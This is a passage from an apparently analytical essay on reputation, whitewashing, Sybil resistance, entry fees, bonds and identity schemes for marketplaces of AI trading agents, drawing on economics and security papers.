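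The participants in that experiment stayed in the same group unless the others expelled them. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) studied 216 people who changed groups between rounds. In some conditions, participants could send notes about former group members to those members' next groups. In one condition, the new group could also vote to exclude somebody before playing. Participants readily passed on information, and others used it to exclude people who had behaved selfishly. This made it safer for the remaining members to contribute. People who returned after exclusion cooperated about as much as those who had never been excluded, which supports giving offenders another chance.

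Kamei and Putterman (2015) tested whether people would pay to warn strangers. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas and had no financial reason to report a partner. Most cooperators still paid to report a defector when the report could reduce the defector's future gains and help the defector's next partner.

These experiments show that people often overcome the second-order free-rider problem without a judge or a threat against those who fail to punish. They are weaker evidence about AI agents, which may not share people's anger at cheats or sympathy for future victims. The expulsion experiment also gave participants accurate information about contributions, whereas traders in a real market may have to decide whom to believe.

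### Wrongful boycotts and ways back

A competitor can use a false accusation to get rid of a rival. The Maghribi letters contain complaints about this. One trader in Mahdia, in present-day Tunisia, denied a rumour that he had intruded on other merchants' trade and claimed it was meant to drive him out of the city. Edwards and Ogilvie add that people may also make false accusations to get compensation, a form of cheating that Greif's model leaves out. They doubt that a group could sensibly punish anyone based on such disputed reports. The law merchant's compensation payments would create the same temptation if the judge could not recognise false complaints.

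Exclusion can also enforce harmful rules. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six traders and two rounds, in which each trader earns 25 a round if all follow a bad custom and 100 if all abandon it. Without exclusion, they all abandon it and earn 200 each. But if the traders expel anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, there is another equilibrium in which they all follow it in that round and earn only 125 each. A lone dissenter would earn 40 and then lose 150 while excluded. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest refusing to hire Black workers as one example of such a custom.

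Competing sellers also have a reason to misuse exclusion, since they gain from removing a rival that charges less. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen observe that sellers usually can't expel a price-cutter unless all sellers need certification from a body that the group controls. A registry of AI suppliers run by the largest suppliers could become such a body. Requiring evidence that an agent broke a specific agreement before excluding it would make it harder to expel price-cutters, since charging less doesn't in itself break an agreement.

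An agent also needs some way to challenge a false entry. Yahya, the Tunisian trader, asked a judge to help convince others of his innocence and wrote that his only wish was to clear his name. Suppose a platform's appeals cancel 80% of false entries and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. In the example above, false entries fall from 2% of rounds to 0.4%, and honest agents spend less than 1% of their time excluded under a two-round penalty. A cheat's expected loss falls from 1.71 to 1.54, which is still enough to deter cheating. But permanent exclusion would still remove an honest agent after 250 rounds on average, or about nine days for the company with 200 purchases a week.

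Short exclusions with appeals therefore look much safer for honest agents than permanent bans. But if a cheat has good alternatives or the platform misses most offences, penalties must be long to deter cheating, and this advantage disappears. Readmission also comes too early if the record of an offence disappears before anyone acts on it, as in Li and Lukyanov's model of cleared marks.

A cheat could also regain good standing through restitution, which in the standard game means cooperating for one round while its partner defects. The cheat gets 0 instead of 2 in that round, a loss of 1.8 at δ = 0.9, which is more than the 1 it gained by cheating. The partner gets 3, so it has no reason to turn the cheat away. Ali and Miller construct an equilibrium of this kind for three players, in which guilty players work for free to earn forgiveness. They found it hard to extend to larger groups where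 players don't all know who is guilty.

Short penalties and restitution don't reform an agent that always defects. It would return after each two-round exclusion and cheat another partner. A platform could permanently ban any agent with recorded defections in three consecutive deals. If recording errors are independent and occur in 2% of deals, an honest agent has an eight-in-a-million chance of three false entries in any given run of three deals. An opportunist could avoid the ban by cooperating between defections, but it would still lose two rounds of trade after each one. Competitors could also coordinate false complaints to produce three entries in a row, so the platform would need to hear an appeal before making a ban permanent.

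## New names and false names

An agent's record and the penalties based on it attach to its name, so an agent can escape those penalties by returning under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. Suppose a market registers new names for free and its members trust newcomers. A supplier's agent that cheats in every round of the standard game and takes a new name after each one gets 3 per round, while an honest agent gets 2. Cheating is then the better choice at any discount factor, even if every partner reads the record and every entry is accurate.

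*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) repeats a press report about a woman who faked an eating disorder in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to other groups, and when one of those banished her, she joined another.

An agent with a good record still wants to keep it, so a market can deter cheating by treating unknown agents worse than agents with good records. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new names.

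### How much cooperation survives

Friedman and Resnick work out how large that cost has to be. In their model, agents meet in random pairs each round. After each round, a fixed share of agents leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any agent can take a new name for free before each round, and nothing connects it to the old one. The payoffs in their model are 1 lower than in the standard game, so the figures below add the 1 back. If a tenth of the agents leave each round, an agent plays ten rounds on average and δ is 0.9.

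If agents can't change names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Under this rule, every agent cooperates with newcomers and with partners that followed the rule last round, and defects for one round against a partner that broke it. With mistakes in 1% of rounds, the average payoff is still at least 1.98.

This rule fails when agents can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with it. Full cooperation remains an equilibrium if nobody makes mistakes and everyone threatens to defect forever after any defection. As with contagion, a single mistake would then end all trade. In a gentler version, agents distrust newcomers only in the round after somebody defects. In a large market somebody defects by accident in almost every round, so agents would distrust newcomers almost all the time.

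In the arrangement that survives mistakes, newcomers cooperate with established agents, who sometimes defect against them, depending on a public random draw. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established agents. At δ = 0.9, established agents must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 on average in its first round. It recovers roughly half of this later, by defecting against newcomers once it is established. The average payoff in the market is 1.95 instead of 2.

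Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large market where mistakes are rare but do happen. Their proof works roughly like this:

1. An agent that cheats gains 1 and can return in the next round as a newcomer. To deter it, keeping the old name must be worth at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, more than starting again.
2. The market can't create this gap only after a theft. In a large market, one more defection goes unnoticed among the accidental ones, much as one more defector does in Sugaya and Wolitzky's later argument, so the treatment of newcomers in the next round can't depend much on it.
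3. The cheapest way to create the gap is for established agents to defect against cooperating newcomers. The newcomer loses 2 and the established agent gains 1, which puts them 3 apart at a total cost of 1. If both defect, each loses 1, so the total cost is 2 and their meeting does nothing to separate them.

Friedman and Resnick also assume that agents occasionally lose their names by accident. Without this assumption, market participants could detect a single extra name by counting the new ones, which would be unrealistic.

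Dues reduce each agent's total payoff by about half a point, however long it lives. If agents expected 1,000 rounds instead of ten, the average payoff per round would be 1.9995. Easily replaced names are therefore a small burden for a company that makes 200 purchases a week, if all its deals are about the same size. It takes a much bigger deterrent to stop a cheat that can use a new name to steal one very large prepayment.

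Newcomers to real markets face dues of various kinds. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and new sellers who had to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

### Fees, dues and bonds

A platform can also charge an explicit entry fee for each name. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name pays the fee in the next round, so the fee F must satisfy δF ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, the fee must be at least 1.11.

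Both sides could also defect whenever one of them is new. A returning cheat then loses as much as it would from exclusion with an outside payoff of 1, so it takes two rounds to deter it. An honest newcomer loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 out of an expected lifetime payoff of 20, or about 9.5%.

A newcomer's partners also lose. When a tenth of the agents in the market are new each round, 19% of agents are in their first two rounds, and about 34% of meetings involve at least one of these agents. The average payoff falls to 1.66.

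| Remedy at δ = 0.9 | What a newcomer pays | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Names that nobody can change | nothing | 2.00 |
| Entry fee, shared among agents | 1.11, returned on average | 2.00 |
| Dues paid to established agents | 1.05, about half returned | 1.95 |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 1.90, none returned | 1.66 |

A fee does so little harm to the market because it only transfers money, whereas mutual defection prevents trades that would have benefited both sides. Friedman and Resnick consider dividing each round's fees equally among the agents that played in the previous round. An honest agent then gets its fee back on average. But some agents would stay just to collect their share, and agents that expect to leave early would not recover their fee.

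A fee that the platform keeps turns some honest agents away. Suppose an agent earns 1 per round without trading. One honest deal adds only 1 to that, so an agent that needs a single deal won't pay 1.11 to enter. A cheat that plans a single theft will pay, because it ends up with 3 − 1.11 = 1.89, which is more than the 1 it would earn without trading. A fee just high enough to stop whitewashing therefore keeps out honest one-off traders and lets in dishonest ones. Two rounds of mutual defection would stop the one-off cheat, but they would also leave an honest agent that needs only one or two deals with nothing to gain from the market.

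Differences in wealth make fees harder to set. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. At δ = 0.9, a fee that deters the wealthy must be at least 111, but a poor player gains only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation.

A bond is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats and gets back if it leaves honestly. If the platform catches every theft, a bond of 1 removes the gain from cheating in the standard game, and if it catches half, the bond must be 2. An honest agent that needs one deal loses only the use of its money for a while. The one-off cheat, which an entry fee fails to deter, risks losing its bond. Friedman and Resnick still prefer fees, because a bond requires a central authority to decide who misbehaved, and many people on the internet distrust such authorities. That objection is weaker where a platform already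 rules on complaints, as Milgrom, North and Weingast's law merchant does.

### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick favour giving people names they cannot replace. An issuer gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each arena, such as one marketplace or a group of related forums. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those who do. Anyone who chooses the special identifier is therefore committed to keeping the record attached to it, and newcomers who choose it no longer have to let established members defect against them at first. Unlike an entry fee, this scheme doesn't exclude people who lack money.

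The issuer must check that the applicant is who it claims to be and that it has not already received an identifier for that arena. It doesn't need to know which identifier the applicant uses. Friedman and Resnick rely on a cryptographic method called a blind signature, which they compare to carbon paper in an envelope:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with its true identity.
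2. The issuer checks the signature and its list of earlier applicants, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter.
3. The applicant opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to its partners.

The issuer can still guess who holds an identifier if it first appears just after somebody applied, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. Competing issuers would have to share their lists, or a cheat could get one identifier from each. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to be the sole issuer and auditing the winner to make sure it never gives anyone two identifiers.

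Checking applicants takes the most work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice somebody must do it by hand or in person, and that the issuer must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Revocation conflicts with the sealed envelope, which keeps the issuer from learning the name. If an applicant claims to have lost its name, the issuer can't cancel the old one, and a replacement would let a cheat start again.

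### Many names at once

A whitewasher uses one name after another, while a Sybil attacker uses many at once. The attacker can escape punishment and also make its names vouch for one another. Sybil attacks also weaken dues. If agents can choose their partners, a new name can pay its dues to an older name with the same owner, so the owner loses nothing. An entry fee that the platform divides equally among names has a similar weakness, since an operator with many names collects many shares.

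John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, gave the attack its usual name in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper asks how a computer can tell whether two strangers on a network are different parties. It can rely on a trusted authority, test the strangers itself, or trust other parties that vouch for them. Douceur shows that the last two methods fail in large networks under any realistic conditions.

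A test of whether names belong to different parties has to demand something that one party could not do twice at once. The computer running the test might ask each name to solve a hard puzzle, store a large file, or reply within a short time. But a party with 1,000 times the minimum resources can pass for 1,000 names. If a small shop's laptop must be able to pass, an operator with a data centre can pass many times. The computer must also test all names at the same time, because otherwise even a weak attacker can pass with one name, free its resources, and pass again with the next.

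Vouching can let an attacker multiply its false names. Suppose a name needs ten others to vouch for it. An attacker that gets ten names accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with the resources for only one name can get many accepted if honest parties run their tests at different times. If there are 1,000 honest parties, it can present a different name to each group of ten and get all ten to vouch for it, which gives it 100 accepted names.

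Douceur concludes that a large system needs an authority to certify identities, though the authority may be hidden. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses.

### Scores that resist false praise

A market that can't prevent false names can try to limit their influence. Suppose an operator registers ten suppliers and has each one post a good review of the other nine. The 90 reviews cost the operator almost nothing, and each name now has nine good reviews and no complaints. An honest supplier with 20 real customers, eight of whom wrote reviews, looks less popular. A buyer's agent that requires five good reviews accepts all ten false names. If the agent rejects one of them after a theft, it still accepts the other nine.

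*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) shows that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. An attacker could copy the whole market by creating a false counterpart for every real agent and every real rating. Since the copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, a symmetric function must give the false copy of the most trusted agent the same score as the real one. More reviews or a more sophisticated formula don't help as long as the function is symmetric.

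Functions that start from an agent the viewer already trusts can do better. Traupman describes one that uses maximum flow, which treats trust like water moving through pipes of limited width. Suppose the buyer's agent has bought goods worth $5,000 from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler has bought goods worth $200 from the first of the operator's ten names. No more than $200 of trust can flow from the buyer to any of the ten, however much they praise one another, because all of it must pass through the wholesaler's one real purchase.

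This protects each name's score but not the total across names. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that a maximum-flow score resists attempts to raise any one name above its proper value, yet lets an attacker profit from many names with modest scores. In the example, all ten names have a score of $200. If the buyer prepays each name up to that amount, one real sale lets the operator steal $2,000.

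| Rule for prepaying | Limit for each false name | Most that ten names can steal |
|---|---|---|
| At least five good reviews | none | no limit |
| Maximum flow, applied to each name | $200 | $2,000 |
| Maximum flow, shared by all names | $200 | $200 |

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a shared limit on losses in payments between AI agents. Buyers can lose no more than the total capacity of the links that connect honest agents to the attacker's names. Adding names behind those links, or having them give each other higher ratings, does not raise the limit. The attacker can raise it only by gaining more capacity from honest agents, perhaps by making real deliveries first.

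Stannat and colleagues also warn that a market can be unsafe even when its reputation scores are limited. Personalised PageRank, a well-known method, never gives a score above 1, so false names can't accumulate unlimited scores. But an attacker can still add a single false name, link it heavily to its own name, and obtain far more work from others than it contributed.

An honest newcomer with no links has a flow limit of zero, the same as a false name. It has to earn its first link, for instance by shipping before it is paid, which is another form of dues. Each buyer also gets its own scores, because the calculation starts from that buyer's past dealings. A registry that publishes one number per agent can use flow limits only if it chooses, for everyone, whom to trust at the start.

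### When software holds the names

Running many accounts takes a person time, but software can create names, keep up their correspondence and review their deals automatically. *AgentValve* discusses ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and recording their reputations. The standard itself lists Sybil manipulation as a risk, and *AgentValve* cites a study that put the median cost of pushing a score past a trust threshold between $0.0027 and $0.055 on the chains examined. If an agent can restore its standing for 5.5 cents, the fee formula at δ = 0.9 implies that losing that standing deters only thefts worth less than about 5 cents.

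Traupman mentions websites that slow down automatic registration by making new users pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. A marketplace for AI agents can't screen applicants this way, because its legitimate applicants are programs too.

Software agents may also need larger bonds, because an agent can handle many deals at once and may cheat all its partners before the first complaint is recorded. If it holds 50 prepaid orders of $20 each, it can steal $1,000, and a $20 bond offers almost no protection. The bond should cover everything the agent could take before anyone reacts. A platform could enforce this by refusing new prepayments once the total value of open orders equals the bond. Splitting the business among ten names wouldn't help the cheat, because each name would need its own bond.

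*Trustless Agents Plus* (TAP), a developer's design for ERC-8004 agents, proposes a penalty that doesn't require a deposit. An agent links its names on several blockchains to one main identity, which it can't transfer. Authorised parties can deduct points from the combined score after misconduct, and the deduction remains even if the agent unlinks the name involved. But the main identity derives from an account that the operator controls, and the proposal doesn't prevent the operator from opening another account to avoid the penalty. It also gives a score its full weight only after 1,024 reviews. An honest supplier would need a long time to collect that many, whereas someone with nine false names could reach the total in an afternoon by writing 114 reviews under each.

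Several recent proposals instead tie each agent's name to a verified principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack much like the one by the ten suppliers above, in which one agent's many identities build clean histories by endorsing one another. The paper's main remedy is to let other agents see when several names belong to the same principal. A buyer could then treat the operator's 90 reviews as self-praise. As a backup, the paper recommends searching for groups of names with similar behaviour or registration data.

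*Binding Agent ID* (2025) outlines how such a link could work without publishing the principal's details. A legal entity must pass a bank-style identity check before it can register an agent, and a zero-knowledge proof shows others that it passed without revealing the information behind the check. This makes each new principal cost money, but it doesn't ensure that each one is a different person. If forming a company costs $200, an operator can set up ten for $2,000 and have ten verified principals. The cost works like an entry fee, so at δ = 0.9 having to form a new company deters thefts of up to about $180.

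Verifying an agent's name doesn't establish who is responsible for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists two threats that identity systems for agents must handle: swarms of individually valid names, and owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) says that existing work has not fully solved how to verifiably connect a user, the code and the responsible party. Proposals like these are designs, and they give no evidence yet that buyers lose less money when agents use them.

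The main objection to verified principals is privacy. Friedman and Resnick point out that a support forum for people with AIDS could not function if members had to reveal who they were. Companies could also lose commercial secrets, because a supplier that can recognise all of a company's purchasing agents can add up their orders and guess what the company plans to build. Public links between names and principals would also let a government or a competitor follow a person's agents from one market to another.

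Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that online misconduct usually results from disposable identities rather than anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each person who attends receives one online persona without giving a real name. If all the parties take place at the same time, they meet Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests. They also test for physical presence, which no attacker has more of than anyone else, because nobody can be in two places at once. An AI agent can't attend, but its principal can, and can then register agents under the persona. Without a rule about which employees may register agents for it, a company could still collect one persona per employee.

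Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope offers the same kind of compromise. All of a company's agents in one marketplace could share a permanent pseudonym with no visible connection to the company or to its pseudonyms elsewhere. A theft by one agent would then count against all of them in that marketplace, and the company would reveal its trading pattern only there.

The privacy gained this way also lets a supplier banned from one marketplace enter the next with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick describe this as a choice of how large to make the arena, from one category of eBay auctions to every auction site on the internet. Marketplaces for routine goods could probably share one arena without much harm. Separate arenas with larger bonds may be better for medical supplies or legal services, since buyers there have more to hide and a bond works without a record from other arenas.

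## What counts as the same agent

A permanent pseudonym keeps an agent's name the same, but the owner can still replace the entire system that uses the name. A supplier's agent that delivered 500 orders last year may run on a different model today, with new instructions and an empty memory.

Buyers consult records because past conduct helps them predict what an agent will do, and because the prospect of a bad entry gives the agent a reason to behave. For a human trader these two reasons usually go together, because the person who earned the record also decides whether to ship the next order and loses customers by keeping the money without shipping. An AI agent's conduct comes from its model, instructions and memory, but its principal loses the business if it cheats. Buyers can use the record to predict the agent's conduct as long as the software stays the same, and the prospect of a bad entry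 deters cheating if whoever controls the software would lose trade when others refused to deal with that name.

| Situation | What the old record still predicts | Who loses if others refuse the name |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same name | Little, if conduct depends on the model | The principal, even if the developer made the change |
| Wiped memory | Conduct that comes from the model and instructions | The principal |
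| New instructions | Little, if instructions decide whether the agent cheats | The principal, unless it is about to leave the market |
| A thousand copies under one name | What a typical copy does | Everyone who trades under the name |
| One model under many rival names | Faults in the model, but not a principal's intentions | Only the principal behind that name |

### Updates, wipes and new instructions

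An agent that steals in 0.6% of its deals has only a 5% chance of completing 500 without a theft, so a clean record of that length is strong evidence about an agent that hasn't changed. After a model update, a cautious buyer might count only the deals made since, and would need 29 clean ones to rule out even a 10% theft rate with the same confidence. Models can differ by much more than that, as GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini did in Affonso's games.

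The supplier still has a reason to test a new model before switching, since it will lose customers if the agent starts stealing. But the supplier may not know exactly what has changed. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks.

An agent's record predicts its behavior better after a memory wipe than after a change of model or instructions. A wiped agent may still break promises that were stored only in its memory. A wipe can also make an agent safer, for example by removing instructions to steal that an attacker had planted, and a bad record would then overstate the risk. But if buyers forgave every agent whose owner reported a wipe, any owner whose agent had stolen could report one. The owner kept the stolen money, so the record should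 stay with the owner.

Changing an agent's instructions can completely change how it behaves. Suppose that after 500 deliveries, a supplier changes its agent's instructions from "fill every order" to "raise as much cash as possible this month". Those deliveries are then poor evidence about the next one. A supplier that expects to stay in business has good reason not to do this, but one that plans to close next month has little to lose, so its record doesn't deter it from cheating.

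Buyers can't reliably spot such changes by watching the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, points out that the same prompt can produce different actions on successive runs, so behaviour can't prove identity. *Binding Agent ID* instead treats the program as the identity and uses cryptographic proofs to show that nobody has substituted other code. This would expose a swapped program, but a harmless bug fix also changes the program, so buyers wouldn't know whether a change had made the agent less honest.

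### Selling a name

A supplier that plans to close still has a reason to behave if it can sell its name. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) models sellers that each trade for only one round. Each can buy a name from the previous seller, and customers trust only names with no history of abuse.

A series of short-lived owners can be as trustworthy as one permanent owner if each can sell the name. In the standard game, an honest owner earns 2 and sells the name in the next round for a price p, which is worth δp today. An owner that cheats earns 3 and is left with a worthless name. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if δp is at least 1, so at δ = 0.9 the name must sell for at least 1.11. A clean name adds 1 per round to its owner's earnings, so competition between new suppliers could push its price up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10 at δ = 0.9. At a price of 1/(1 − δ), honesty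 requires δ ≥ 1/2, the same condition as for a supplier that trades forever.

Owners have a reason to protect a name only as long as customers trust it, because nobody will pay for a name that customers no longer trust.

A thief can also buy a name with a clean record. If the name costs 10, the thief loses money by stealing only one prepayment, because that theft earns it just 2 more than not trading. But a software agent can accept many orders at once, so the thief profits if it collects six prepayments before the first complaint appears.

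*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models a market where customers can't see when names are sold. Sellers always trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. Roughly, if a good name proved that its owner was good, a bad seller would want one too. Hidden sales therefore make a name's record less reliable for predicting its owner's conduct.

Sales of names can preserve the incentive to behave well. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis shows that owners keep making an effort until the end of their careers because they want to sell a good name. If customers can see the sales, the market for names can collapse, and this incentive disappears with it. Filipovich (2000) disputes the benefit, finding in several models with imperfectly informed buyers that trade in names doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse. Marvel and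 Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but can expect their reputations to earn them less while they are working.

A market for names can survive even when customers see the sales. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) describe an equilibrium in which customers see a firm change hands and believe that the new owner is good too. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also finds that customers can keep trusting a name after they see it sold, and that competent firms can set themselves apart. The value of a name after a public sale therefore depends on what customers expect of its buyer.

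For AI agents, public sales of names look safer. The buyer of an agent's name can replace the software the same day, whereas the buyer of a human business usually inherits its staff and their habits. Owners can transfer names registered under ERC-8004, so such a replacement could happen on a public registry. A marketplace could show each sale and at first limit the new owner to five open prepayments. With that limit, a thief in the example would at best break even, while an honest owner that fills one order per round could trade normally.

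Owners can also lend names, but Chan and colleagues expect them to hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to the name's reputation. Unlike a seller, the lender would still own the name afterwards and bear the loss.

### Many copies, one name

If a thousand copies share a name and each completes one deal a day, buyers have a thousand observations by the evening. But copies can behave differently if their users instruct them differently or an attacker takes control of one. The shared record also collects errors faster. If 2% of entries wrongly show a theft, the name gets about 20 false entries a day, so buyers can't refuse to deal with it over a single report of theft.

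If one company owns all the copies, it bears the whole loss when one of them cheats. The incentive to be honest is weaker if a thousand small suppliers use copies under a single brand, because each keeps the proceeds of its own thefts and shares the loss of reputation with everyone else. At δ = 0.9, a supplier trading under its own name would lose 9 from permanent exclusion. If buyers respond to a theft by withdrawing the same amount of business from a brand shared by ten suppliers, the one that cheats loses 0.9 and gains 1, so it cheats. With a thousand suppliers, it loses only 0.009. To deter it, buyers would have to withdraw 1,000, and 999 of that would fall on suppliers that did nothing wrong. A single company can create the same problem if it pays each sales team according to the profit of that team's agent.

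The economist Jean Tirole published a theory of reputations shared by members of a group in 1996. The working-paper version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), assumes that outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly. Outsiders who saw it perfectly would have no need to judge members by their group, and members would have no reason to protect the group's reputation if outsiders saw none of their conduct.

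In Tirole's model, one bad period can damage a group permanently. Suppose a tenth of the suppliers under a brand never cheat, a tenth always do, and the rest cheat when it pays. A large order earns a supplier 3 more than a small one, and cheating on either gains 1. Buyers learn of a supplier's past cheating 40% of the time, and they place large orders only if they think the supplier is at least 70% likely to be honest. Each round, a tenth of the suppliers leave and new ones replace them, so δ is 0.9.

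When the opportunists behave, a supplier with no known thefts has a 93% chance of being honest and gets large orders. An opportunist that started cheating and never stopped would gain 10 in total and lose 10.8 through missed large orders, so it stays honest. The brand can then collapse as follows:

1. For one round, cheating becomes unusually profitable, and every opportunist cheats. They continue afterwards, because in this example further thefts don't make buyers any more likely to learn of their past.
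2. New suppliers arrive with clean records, but buyers can't tell them from thieves whose past they have missed. Even if every new opportunist behaved honestly, buyers would place only small orders with suppliers that had no known thefts for the next eight rounds.
3. A new opportunist that cheats during those eight rounds gains 5.7 and later loses at most 5.2 through missed large orders. It therefore cheats.
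4. Opportunists that arrive later face the same suspicion and make the same choice. The brand never recovers, even after all the original thieves have left.

Tirole applies similar reasoning to a firm that has lost its reputation for quality. If replacing its whole workforce is too expensive, the firm may never recover. Replacing a thousand software agents is cheap, but it won't help if the suppliers that instruct them were the ones that chose to cheat.

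Having the group discipline its own members may help more. Tirole points out that a car buyer doesn't know who built the car, but the manufacturer can find out and fire a careless worker. Similarly, a company that runs agents for many suppliers can check its logs and expel a supplier whose agent steals. As with any permanent exclusion at δ = 0.9, the company needs to catch only about 11% of thefts to deter them. It also needs a reason to check, which the threat of losing buyers across the whole brand can provide.

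### One model, many names

Rival suppliers may use the same model under separate names. Suppose 40 of them have each completed 25 deals without a theft. That is too few to rule out a 10% theft rate for any one supplier. If buyers pool the records, they have 1,000 clean deals, enough to rule out even a 0.3% rate of theft caused by the model itself. But any of the 40 suppliers could still instruct its agent to steal.

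Suppose 40 suppliers sell through agents that run on the same model, each under its own name. If one supplier uses its agent to steal from buyers, excluding that agent's name punishes the right principal. If buyers blame the model and refuse all 40 names, the other 39 suppliers lose business because of a rival's theft. A fault in the model is harder to deal with, because any supplier that pays to find and report it also helps its competitors, so each would prefer that another did the testing.

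### Who should bear the reputation

Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes IDs for individual instances. It defines an instance roughly as one chat session, with a particular user and history. The argument for this choice is that instances of the same system can behave very differently. Each ID has one part for the system and another for the instance, and the paper suggests how to handle changes:

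- If the underlying model changes, the system part of the ID changes too. A fine-tuned system, meaning one that has had further training, gets a new system ID linked to the original.
- An instance that a user reloads from a saved history keeps its ID.
- If an instance splits into two branches, each gets a new ID linked to the original. A system that combines several instances also gets a new ID, which can link to theirs.

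The main objection to judging instances is that a principal can easily abandon one and start another. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also avoid the link to an old instance by manually copying its history into a new one.

A record for each model version would combine evidence from many principals and reveal faults that no single principal could detect. But it would be a poor way to punish theft, because a dishonest supplier could switch to another model and leave honest users of the old one with the bad record.

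The developer outlasts any version of its models and can fix a fault for everyone, so a record of its models' failures could encourage better testing. The developer has much less control over what principals tell their agents to do, especially if the principals can modify and run the model themselves. Buyers also might not carry out a threat to refuse every agent built on a major developer's models, because doing so could cut them off from much of the market.

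Deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, are better placed to act because they can examine logs and shut down an agent, much as Tirole's firm can dismiss a worker. But when one deployer supplies a system to another, which modifies it and serves it to a third party, it is unclear whose record a theft belongs on. When principals run their own agents, no separate deployer supervises them.

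The strongest argument for punishing the principal is that it receives the payoffs and persists when its agents are updated, wiped or copied. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking agents to a person or company, much as licence plates link cars to their drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the principal's identity private and reveal it when necessary. *AI Identity* describes credentials that tie an agent to its human or corporate owner. The main objection is that a principal's record may be a poor guide to its newest agent. A company with a good record can still deploy a faulty model, or it may be dishonest and waiting for a theft large enough to justify losing its reputation.

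A marketplace can track reputation for more than one bearer. The 2024 proposal allows an ID to link to incidents involving the instance, the user, one version of a system or all its versions. It is probably best to attach penalties to the principal and use the other records for prediction. For example, a buyer might see that a supplier has completed 4,000 deals with two thefts, but only 12 deals since its last model update. The buyer could keep trading but make only small prepayments until the new version has a longer record. If the agent then stole, the theft would count against the supplier even if it later changed models.

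New versions could also come with a certificate from an auditor, so that buyers don't have to wait for evidence from trades. The 2025 paper suggests certifying properties such as which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy it has. It warns that claims about future behaviour may become outdated the longer an agent runs. Certifiers can also do their job badly. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

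## Leaving a partner

If a supplier cheats a buyer, the buyer can protect itself by no longer ordering from that supplier, and it doesn't need a certificate or a public record to do so. But the supplier can leave too. If it takes the payment and moves on to another customer, the buyer can't retaliate. The freedom to leave therefore protects victims from further losses, but it also lets cheats escape punishment. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how hard it is to start again with a new partner.

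### Cheating and moving on

Suppose agents play the standard game in pairs, and either side can end the partnership after any round. An agent without a partner gets a new one at once, and new partners can't find out anything about each other's past. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) shows that everyone cooperating with new partners from the first round can't be an equilibrium. If everyone did, an agent could defect, leave, and do the same to each new partner, earning 3 a round, the highest payoff in the game. This is how Berker and Conitzer's serial defectors behave. Grim trigger and tit for tat don't deter them at any δ, because both strategies can only retaliate against a partner that stays.

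Everyone cheating and leaving is an equilibrium, and it gives each agent a payoff of 1 per round. To do better, agents with a good partner need something to lose by leaving. One way to create that loss is to make the start of every partnership unattractive.

### A costly start

Berker and Conitzer illustrate this with a game that has three actions. D is defection, and C1 and C2 are two levels of cooperation.

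| | Partner plays D | Partner plays C1 | Partner plays C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays D** | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| **Agent plays C1** | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent plays C2** | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

All agents follow the same planned sequence of actions with each partner. If a partner deviates from the plan, the agent leaves and starts the sequence again with somebody else. No harsher punishment would work, because the partner could escape it by leaving.

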